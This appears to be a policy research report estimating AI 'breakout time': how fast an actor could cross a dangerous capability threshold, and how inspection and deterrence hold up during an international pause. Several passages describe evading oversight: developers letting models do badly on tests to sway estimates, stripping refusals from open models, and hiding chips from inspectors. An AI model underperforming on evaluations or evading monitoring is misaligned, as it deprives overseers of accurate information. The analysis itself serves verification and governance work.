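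The most useful new evidence would measure how much research effort each ECI point adds when a laboratory's chips stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial of the productivity gained from more capable models. They also suggest testing how far labour can replace compute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of both, using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. If a well-run trial found a gain of clearly more than 15% per point, a fixed percentage allowance would no longer be adequate, and estimates would have to assume that breakout time shrinks faster with each permitted advance.

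## How could breakout time be measured?

Breakout time for AI has no standard measure, and nobody seems to have settled on a method since Barnett and Scher raised the question. Analysts can add up the estimated time for each stage of a project, look at how far followers have trailed leaders, run a timed exercise, or ask forecasters. Each method has different weaknesses, so a good estimate would probably combine several.

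### Summing the stages of each route

The first method is to list every route to the end point, estimate how long each stage takes, and pick the quickest route:

breakout time = the shortest total, across all routes, of the stages that cannot overlap

A company might get past the safeguards on an existing model, adapt that model, or train a new one. The number of stages left depends on the actor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the distance to harm as a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, AI supplies others, and the rungs still missing separate the actor from causing harm. A novice and a state programme using the same model can be at very different distances from causing harm, so an analyst has to work out the remaining steps separately for each.

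The method is easy to check because anyone who disagrees with a number can replace it. But forgetting a stage will make the estimate too short, and overlooking a route may make it too long.

Averages can also overstate breakout time, because an actor with enough staff and chips to try several routes at once can expect to finish sooner than the average time for its best route. Suppose an actor has two independent routes, each equally likely to take six months or twelve. Each takes nine months on average. If the actor tries both at once, it finishes in six months unless both are slow, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 7.5 months. With four such routes, the average would be about 6.4 months.

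### Reading historical lags

There is much more data on how long followers take to match leaders. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones on the ECI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Their rule is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of the resampled comparisons that represent uncertainty in the scores. If the rule required a higher score, the average gap would be six months.

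Others have used different tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a calculation by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model on cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers the later GLM-5.3, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

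| Follower | What the test covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open models, January–May 2026 | Many benchmarks (ECI) | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models | Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber skills | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 months | AISI |
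| GLM-5.3 | Cyber (Epoch AI's index) | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open models | Furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, behind American ones | General capability | about 7 months | Emberson, cited by Finke |

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. It has widened slightly compared with Epoch AI's average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, but narrowed compared with the six to ten months AISI measured on cyber for open models from most of 2025.

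These lags are not breakout times, because a lag runs from one model's release to another's, whereas breakout time starts when an actor decides to switch its research capacity. Followers often begin work before the leader releases the model they later match, so a project with a four-month lag may have taken much longer than four months. Followers also learn from a leader that is still making progress, and they know the target is achievable, while an actor trying to go beyond the frontier has much less to copy.

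A breakout could also be faster than the lag suggests, because many followers have fewer chips than the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause, distinguishes the lag from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stand still before the follower drew level. In Gan's main example, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If it has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. These figures are illustrative, since Gan took the six and 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them.

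Lags are more useful for estimating how long a group that can't train its own models must wait for an open one. If the four to seven months in AISI's results applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open model would match its cyber ability between January and April 2027. AISI cautions against assuming this. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before the large jump in cyber capability that AISI saw in April 2026, and open developers may not repeat that jump as quickly. The group would also need the hardware to run the model. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3, another leading open model, lists at least 64 AI chips.

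### Running a timed exercise

A rehearsal would give more direct evidence. An organiser would give a team chips, a model, a budget and a deadline, and ask them to develop a harmless capability that resembles the dangerous one. The clock would start when the team gets its instructions and stop when its model passes a test the team has not seen.

In a cyber exercise, the team might have to train a model to break into simulated networks running software invented for the exercise. In a biology exercise, it might have to restore a model's ability to predict the properties of harmless proteins that the organiser had removed from the training data. Different teams could start with different rungs of the CSIS ladder, which would show how much time each rung saves. A model trained to attack invented software would probably also be better at attacking real software, so the organiser would have to guard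 or delete it afterwards.

AISI's cyber tests seem to be the nearest thing to such an exercise so far, because they give each model a fixed budget. The models got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They also got ten runs, of up to 100 million tokens each, at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

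AISI can't tell from these runs whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. This matters for breakout time because the two weaknesses might need different training to fix. The tests also measure finished models, whereas people would spend most of a breakout improving one.

In a timed exercise, the harmless proxy task may be easier or harder than the dangerous one, and the team starts with colleagues and equipment that a real project would have to assemble. The cost would also keep the number of teams small. If ten teams all failed to finish within three months, the organiser still couldn't rule out, at 95% confidence, that about a quarter of similar teams would succeed (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26). A single quick success would be more informative, because it would prove that the proxy task can be done in that time.

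### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can consider things the other methods leave out, such as the chance that an actor will need a new training method. The organiser of a forecasting exercise would specify the actor, its resources and the end point, then ask each forecaster separately for the times by which the actor has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it. The forecasters would then read one another's reasons and revise their answers before the organiser combined them.

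Forecasts can also supply inputs to the sum of stages. METR has published a template safety policy in which a developer promises to work out scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute. The developer would use them to forecast how much compute its models would need to exceed the policy's thresholds. An analyst could divide that forecast by the speed of an actor's chips to estimate the length of the training run.

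Forecasters have a poor record on AI, mostly because they have expected too little progress. In a 2021 competition, they predicted that the best model would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by mid-2022. The best score was about 50%. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9%. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025.

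Forecasters who made the same mistake about a breakout would overestimate how long it would take. But those questions were about the whole field, which was adding chips and staff every year. A breakout is a single project with roughly fixed resources, and single projects often overrun, so forecasters could instead underestimate the time.

The accuracy of breakout forecasts will also be hard to check, because most actors will never attempt a breakout. A partial remedy is to test the same forecasters on related questions that will resolve, such as when an open model will first match Astra on AISI's simulated network, and give more weight to those who do well.

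### A worked example

Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and a model just below the threshold for autonomous attacks on hardened systems. On 1 January 2027, the company decides to cross the threshold and doesn't try to hide it. It can give its current model more reinforcement learning or train a stronger base model first.

The table below uses these assumptions:

- The main run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the reinforcement learning takes 5 × 10^25. Both figures are illustrative.
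- The company uses all its chips in the low case and half of them in the other two.
- Utilisation in the main run is 40%, 25% and 15% in the low, middle and high cases. In reinforcement learning it is 20%, 10% and 5%. All of these except the 40% fall within the ranges that Denain and Wu used in their main text.

| Stage | Where the number comes from | Low (days) | Middle (days) | High (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
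| **Route 1: train the current model further** | | | | |
| Preparing data, environments and small experiments | Assumed | 14 | 60 | 120 |
| Reinforcement learning | Calculated from the assumptions above | 3 | 12 | 23 |
| Testing and repairs | Assumed | 3 | 21 | 90 |
| Total | | 20 | 93 | 233 |
| **Route 2: train a new base model first** | | | | |
| Preparing data, environments and small experiments | Assumed | 30 | 90 | 180 |
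| Main run | Calculated from the assumptions above | 15 | 46 | 77 |
| Reinforcement learning | Calculated from the assumptions above | 3 | 12 | 23 |
| Testing and repairs | Assumed | 3 | 21 | 90 |
| Total | | 51 | 169 | 370 |

The preparation times assume that staff already use AI in their work. For comparison, Anthropic needed about a month in April 2026 to rebuild the system that ran its training environments. The 14 days in the low case are realistic only if the company already has most of the environments it needs. The three days of reinforcement learning are also optimistic, because they would leave time for only two rounds of attempts as long as Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser. The company would have to train on shorter tasks.

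Preparation is the longest stage in every case, at 49 to 70% of the total, and has the weakest evidence. A timed exercise that measured only preparation would therefore improve the estimate more than better data on chips. This conclusion depends on the size of the main run. If the end point needed ten times as much compute, the main run in the middle case would take 463 days and the other stages would matter much less. For an actor without a data centre, construction would probably be the longest stage.

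The company's breakout time is 20 to 233 days if further training (Route 1) is enough, and 51 to 370 days if it is not. OpenAI's attempt to retrain gpt-oss for hacking is a reason to doubt the shorter range, because the extra training barely improved the model. But until someone tests further training on a model close to the threshold, other governments can't safely dismiss that range.

### Why the low end matters

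Suppose those governments need 90 days to detect the attempt and respond. They would have just enough time under the middle estimate of 93 days and plenty under the middle estimate of 169 days, but they would be too late under the low estimates of 20 and 51 days.

The low end of a breakout time estimate is a better guide than the middle to how fast a response must be. An actor has roughly an even chance of breaking out faster than a middle estimate, so a response that takes that long would come too late for about half of breakouts.

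In practice the proportion would probably be higher, because actors choose whether to attempt a breakout. A company that already has a proven method and a stock of suitable environments knows it could move quickly, so it has more reason to try than a company that expects to need a year. The breakouts that happen will therefore tend to be the faster ones.

Overestimating breakout time may cause the other parties to miss their only chance to respond, while underestimating it leads them to bear the burden of unnecessary inspections or limits. Some advocates of a pause have allowed for this by proposing a target of two to three years, so that the true figure would still be at least one year if the estimate were badly wrong.

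The low end of a breakout time estimate needs a definition, such as the time that only one attempt in ten would beat. Without one, a pessimistic enough analyst could always come up with a lower number, until the low end is zero and no limit is strict enough. Adding up the low figures for each stage does not give that time. If each stage had a one-in-ten chance of being that quick, and the stages were independent, all four stages of Route 2 would be that quick only once in 10,000 attempts.

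For independent stages, a rough one-in-ten figure comes from combining the distances between the middle and low estimates:

169 − √(60² + 31² + 9² + 18²) ≈ 99 days

A skilled team with a proven method will be quick at most stages, so the stage times are not independent. A reasonable low end for Route 2 is therefore between 51 and 99 days, and closer to 51 if the same team or method speeds up every stage. Most of that range is shorter than the 90-day response. The comparison should also be cautious about response time, using a slow response rather than a typical one.

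### What would corrupt the measure

Outsiders may not know a company's starting point, because companies do not always release their best models. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. If a company has an unreleased model or has quietly finished its preparation, an outsider will overestimate its breakout time by counting stages that the company no longer has to complete.

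Weak testing has a similar effect, because an analyst who starts from scores that are too low may place an actor too far from the end point and overestimate its breakout time. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how dangerous-capability tests could give early warning of approaching risks. Such warning depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. AISI made no special effort to elicit capabilities and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models as a result. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, although anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

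Actors will also try to influence the estimate once it has consequences. If a short breakout time brings tighter limits, a company has reason to let its model do badly on tests or to leave useful data out of its declaration. A state that wants concessions might prefer to look closer to breakout than it is, since it could then offer to move further away in exchange.

Developers already have commercial reasons to aim for high scores on public tests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored six points lower than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and 36 points lower on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. The two tests cover different work, so tuning for the public one may not explain the whole difference. Inspectors should still prefer private tests, and replace them before developers learn what is in them.

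Publishing an estimate can shorten breakout time. A violator could learn from a table like the one above which route is fastest and which stage to prepare in advance. If the response time is public, the violator also knows its deadline. Governments could publish the method and the final range and show the details only to inspectors. But outsiders would then have trouble checking the result, as Heinonen found when he tried to reproduce the US government's one-year figure for Iran without knowing its assumptions. An independent group with access to the details could check the result if the parties trusted the group to keep them secret.

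## How does breakout time change during a pause?

If two countries pause AI development but keep installing chips, breakout time gets shorter every month, even if neither country breaks the rules and no model improves.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how fast breakout time changes during a pause. In the scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to stop improving their AI models for 36 months. Both continue their safety research and keep adding chips. The follower then secretly resumes development while the leader waits. Breakout time here is how long the follower takes to match the leader's frozen model. To keep its lead, the leader has to discover the breakout and restart before the follower catches up.

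Gan asks what an agreement like Plan A would need in order to hold. Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China pause AI development in 2035, once models match top human experts, and restart in 2040.

### Why a six-month lead can last for twelve

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it picks up from the leader. Own research closes the gap by a fixed amount each month, a. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left, δ. If the leader has stopped and the gap is G, the gap shrinks each month by:

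a + δG

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, it was moving at a + δG₀, so its lag in months was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves only u:

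catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

A 12-month catch-up and a six-month lag give a ratio of 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Then δ = ln(4.9)/12, or about 0.13, so diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. At the halt, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress.

The table follows such a follower, with the initial gap set at 100.

| Months since the leader halted | Gap left | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
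|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 13 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest, because it has less and less left to copy. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would not slow down like this, and would catch up in six months.

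The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from training on the output of American models and using American algorithms. Nobody has directly measured how much of China's progress comes from such diffusion. Gan infers the share from the lead and the catch-up time, and the result is sensitive to both. With a 12-month catch-up, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94% of China's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

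A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead indefinitely, as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's baseline, it could do this with only 0.86% of its compute on capability research. But at that pace its lead would shrink almost to nothing, and it would have hardly any time to respond to a change in the follower's behaviour.

### Why the time shrinks while the gap stays the same

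Gan assumes that both countries double their compute every six months, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Research speed at a given level of capability therefore doubles every year. Nobody is supposed to use this capacity to improve models during the pause, but a follower that cheats in the second year can do research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day.

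In the simple formula, a has doubled after a year, so u falls from 3.9 to just under 2 and the catch-up time falls to 8.2 months. After two years, a has quadrupled and the catch-up time is 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up while the follower is catching up, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months. The catch-up time falls by less than half each year because diffusion does not depend on the follower's chips and still accounts for much of the early progress.

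The leader could cheat too. It has nobody ahead to learn from, so its breakout depends entirely on its own research and gets faster more quickly. Suppose a secret programme by the leader would need 12 months at the start of the pause to reach a decisive capability. If it starts d months into the pause, Gan's assumptions imply that it needs:

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

That is 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 after two.

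### Detecting the breakout in time

The leader keeps its lead if:

detection delay + restart time < catch-up time

Once restarted, the leader's research must also move at least as fast as the follower's. Under a fixed inspection standard, inspectors will eventually find a breakout too late for the leader to restart before the follower draws level. If inspectors find a breakout after ten months and the leader can restart immediately, the leader has two months to spare at the start of the pause, when the follower needs twelve months to draw level. After a year of compliance, the follower would need only 8.6 months, less than the ten that inspectors take.

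A country would also need time to restart, probably more than OpenAI needed after its September pause. After two years, it might have moved its researchers to other work, and its government would need to believe the evidence and agree to act. If all of that took two months, the leader would have ten months to detect a breakout that began at the start of the pause, 6.6 months for one that began after a year, and 3.7 months for one that began after two years.

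The pause may end before the follower catches up. If it was due to last less than 12 months, the leader would restart on schedule while still ahead, even if it had detected no cheating. The two countries could renew such a pause, but each renewal would have to be shorter than the last. At each renewal, inspectors would also need to confirm that neither side had started cheating, because a follower with several months' head start would need less time than the formula gives.

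### Would both countries pay for the monitoring?

Even if inspectors could detect a breakout in time, the agreement can work only if each country prefers complying to cheating and thinks the agreement is worth the cost of inspections. Gan uses a small game to find out when both conditions hold. The game covers one round of decisions at a review date, when each country chooses whether to pause or advance.

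Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both countries pause or both advance, each expects half the control.

| What happens | Payoff to the country | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
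| It advances and the rival does not respond | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| Both advance | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does, so both advance and get a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers a breakout can restart. Its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and only 0.6 if it waits, so its threat to restart is credible. If it restarts, the cheating country also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

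Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance that a cheat escapes detection for a window of w months is e^(−mw). A country that cheats therefore expects:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Complying has a payoff of 2.5, before subtracting the burden of monitoring, which the country bears either way. Monitoring therefore deters violations if the chance of escaping detection is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. This requires mw to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, that means at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

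Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m. Cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. At that limit, monitoring deters only if the window is at least:

0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. The table assumes that restarting takes no time, so the follower's window equals its catch-up time.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Cost to each country | Worth paying (at most 1.5)? |
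|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but each country would lose more from the monitoring than it gains from the agreement, so neither would agree to another round. Before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not assured, because a country that expects its rival to cheat still does better by cheating too. Both could therefore end up racing even with adequate monitoring.

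By Gan's own estimates, ending the pause at month 18.9 would leave the risk of catastrophe substantially higher than a longer pause would. These estimates come from simulations and are separate from the percentages in the game. A race at full speed carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A joint pause with safety research lowers it to 27% if it lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24 and 2.3% if it lasts 36. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the period when the agreement is hardest to maintain. These figures assume that the first country to finish development also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause leaves the chance at 79%.

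### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

At the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of catching up before anyone found out. In the model, the remaining 32% chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating slightly worse than complying. This holds throughout the pause because monitoring increases as the window shrinks.

That may be enough against a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes. It would offer little protection against one that valued control more highly than expected, overestimated its ability to hide, or had lost control of its military programme. Protection against any of these governments depends on the chance of stopping a breakout that has already begun.

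Preventing most breakouts takes far more monitoring than deterring them does. To cut a breakout's chance of success from 68% to 10% at the start of the pause, monitoring would have to produce ln(10)/12, or 0.19, findings a month. That is six times the rate needed for deterrence, and it would cost each country 5.2, when neither will pay more than 1.5. If both countries spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, a breakout would still have a 51% chance of success at the start and a 62% chance after a year. Monitoring would have to become about 70% cheaper for them to afford a 10% chance even on the first day.

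"Success" here means that the follower reaches the level at which the leader stopped. The follower can succeed in this sense without having built superintelligence or being able to impose its will on anyone.

### Different rivals and different terms

Gan varies the baseline in several ways. The window in the table is the time left to detect a breakout, after subtracting the time needed to restart.

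| Change to the baseline | Window at the start (months) | Last month at which both would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress, not 81% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
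| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | never |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 60% of the control in a race | 12.0 | 2.9 |

Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader would take about 2.7 times the baseline amount of monitoring, which neither country would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the critical window to 3.45 months and make an agreement possible, but the agreement would last only about five months by Gan's formula.

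If the two countries are equal in both capability and compute, a breakout immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, and monitoring cannot catch it before then. An agreement is then possible only if both sides can tolerate a small lead. The countries never cooperate if a six-month lead is decisive, but they cooperate until month 5.7 if only a nine-month lead is decisive.

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for the follower to catch up and the scheduled restart protects the leader. Halving diffusion, for example through better security at the leader's companies, also helps by lengthening the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

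Matched safety research helps sustain cooperation without delaying the follower. In the baseline, the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. If the agreement commits it to match the leader, the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by about a third in Gan's simulation. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% risk raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough to sustain cooperation. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but cooperation would still last longer than in the baseline unless that cost rose by more than 27%.

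### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan chose the cost of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Nobody knows whether actual inspections would cost between half and twice the amount Gan assumed.

Several other inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which offered some of them only as examples. It used an 18-month full-speed takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. It also gave a 75% chance that humans would permanently lose control to AI during the takeoff. The level of risk greatly affects when cooperation ends, but the length of the takeoff has little effect. Doubling the takeoff to 36 months only moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to 19.1.

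When Gan replaces the game's risks with those of the scenario, a race becomes so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than race. Its threat to restart is then not credible, so detection no longer deters anyone. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a much lower full-speed risk of 25%, the threat is credible from the start, but there is less to gain from cooperating and the agreement holds only until month 0.1. The baseline payoffs are therefore rather favourable to an agreement compared with both alternatives.

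The assumption that catching up with the leader is decisive is even more doubtful. In the baseline, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. If only finishing first matters, this breakout gains the follower nothing, and the leader did not need to detect it.

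A temporary lead could still be valuable if the follower could use it before the leader recovered. For example, a lead of a few months in cyberattacks might be long enough to disable a rival's data centres. A short lead is less likely to help with a capability that takes years to turn into power. The critical window therefore matters only for some end points, and anyone applying the model has to specify what the follower would do with its lead.

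The model's monitoring is also simpler than any real system would be. Every finding is true and public, whereas real inspectors would raise false alarms, which could restart the race. The chance of detection is the same every month, although a project might be easiest to spot while it is moving staff and chips. The game is also played only once, which probably makes it too pessimistic, because countries that expect to deal with each other for years have more reason to comply.

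How quickly breakout time shrinks depends on how fast compute grows and how much that growth speeds up research. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year. Under Plan A, it would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, but only 1.3- to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040, according to Forethought's critique of the proposal, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If Gan's timeline were stretched in proportion to this slower later growth, with nothing else changed, cooperation would last just over three years at twofold growth and more than nine at 1.3-fold. Whether it would last through a five-year pause starting in 2035 therefore depends on where in that range growth falls.

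That calculation keeps the 12-month catch-up time at the start, which may be far too long for 2035 because the two countries would by then have hundreds of times as much compute as in 2030. Forethought also cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute would make a takeoff driven by better software about five times as fast, whereas Gan's square root implies it would be only 3.2 times as fast. With the higher figure, the window would shrink about 40% faster.

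A follower with few chips could still pose a risk. In the baseline, its own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute, and it makes most of its early progress by copying. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that inspectors would fail to trace 1.5% of existing chips, which is close to that 1.7%.

Breakout time still shrinks during a pause under nearly all of these changes. In every variation where the cheat needs any time at all, it needs less after two years than at the start. This requires only that the cheat can use its new chips and that more compute speeds up research. A halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead only if the follower learns a lot from the leader. The gap between deterring and preventing does not depend on the model of AI progress, and would appear in any agreement with only enough monitoring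 to make cheating a bad bet.

If both countries also stopped adding chips, *a* would stay constant in the simple formula and the catch-up time would remain at 12 months however long the pause lasted. Better research methods could raise *a* even with a fixed chip stock. Some pause advocates would still let compute grow, because they think it allows safer kinds of AI.

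## How fast could a hidden project move?

The follower in Gan's model cheats in secret but can still use every chip its country owns. A project that has to stay out of declared data centres has far fewer chips, because it can use only those that inspectors have failed to count. Its speed depends on how many of those there are and how much it can learn from research done elsewhere.

The most detailed public estimates accompany Plan A, a proposal the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In one branch of its scenario, a hidden Chinese project starts when the deal takes effect in 2030. By one reader's count, the project's AI matches top human experts in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence in about 2044. The lawful projects reach those levels in 2035 and 2040, about eight and four years earlier. These dates come from a model whose inputs are mostly judgements.

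### How many chips could escape the count?

The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute (median, with an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4%) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States also does its part competently. The forecasters think an American project could probably divert a similar share, but they have studied that case less closely.

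Astral Codex Ten reports that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The untraced 1.5% is just above the top of the supplement's interval, so 98.5% describes a bad case. At the median, inspectors would trace 99.5%. Astral Codex Ten applies 98.5% both to all existing chips and to China's alone, and the number of untraced chips depends on which is meant. If the world had 200 million chips and China owned a tenth of them, 1.5% would be three million of the world's chips but 300,000 of China's.

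The supplement's median estimate is that China could initially divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for inspectors finding the project later. The project in the scenario's Chinese branch is a third of that size, at 500,000. The AI Futures Project puts the world stock at about 200 million at the start of 2029, so 500,000 would be 0.25% of it. The 1.5 million would be 0.5% of 300 million, and presumably refers to a later date when the stock has grown.

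Estimates of chip smuggling are one way to check whether such small percentages are realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and Epoch AI assumes that much of the rest went unnoticed.

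Those 660,000 chips would be only 0.3% of the world stock by 2029, even if they all still worked. But if smuggling continued to supply a third of China's chips, and China owned a tenth of the world's, about 3% of world compute would have been smuggled into China, more than twice the top of the supplement's interval.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A. American officials had no right to inspect Chinese data centres, whereas under the deal each country would let the other in. Smuggled chips may also sit in large buildings that inspectors would find without any sales records. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, said in an interview that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Still, the smuggling estimates show that the starting count may be wrong. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*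 stresses that its own estimate is uncertain and urges Washington to find out more about who uses the chips.

### Why half a million chips would be slow

A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be a little smaller than SpaceXAI was in December 2025, so it could match the scale of that year's largest training run. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 29 days at 40% utilisation, or 77 days at 15%, which may be more realistic for chips spread across several sites.

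The resulting model would probably be much better than those of 2025, because the project could use newer methods. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year until 2029 and the project learned every improvement, the run would match one that used 2025 methods and about 80 times as much compute. The gain would be smaller if many of those improvements worked only on larger clusters.

By 2029, however, the leading developers would have advanced much further. About half of the scenario's 200 million chips are used for open AI research, or 200 for every hidden chip. If five companies shared those 100 million chips equally, each could complete the 29-day run in about 17 hours.

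How much a shortage of chips slows a hidden project depends on how strongly compute affects research speed. Gan assumes that speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project with 1/200 of the chips would move at about 1/14 of the speed. Forethought cites a steeper estimate, in which ten times the compute makes research five times as fast. On that estimate, the same project would move at 1/41 of the speed.

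The table applies both assumptions, and the square root gives the lower figure in each range. The last column compares the project with one of five equal companies, because rivals repeat a lot of one another's work and the world's research chips aren't pooled in a single effort.

| Share of world compute hidden | Years to do one year of the whole world's research | Years to do one year of one leading company's research |
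|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (the scenario's branch) | 14–41 | 6–13 |
| 0.5% (the median) | 10–25 | 4–8 |
| 1.4% (top of the interval) | 6–12 | 3–4 |

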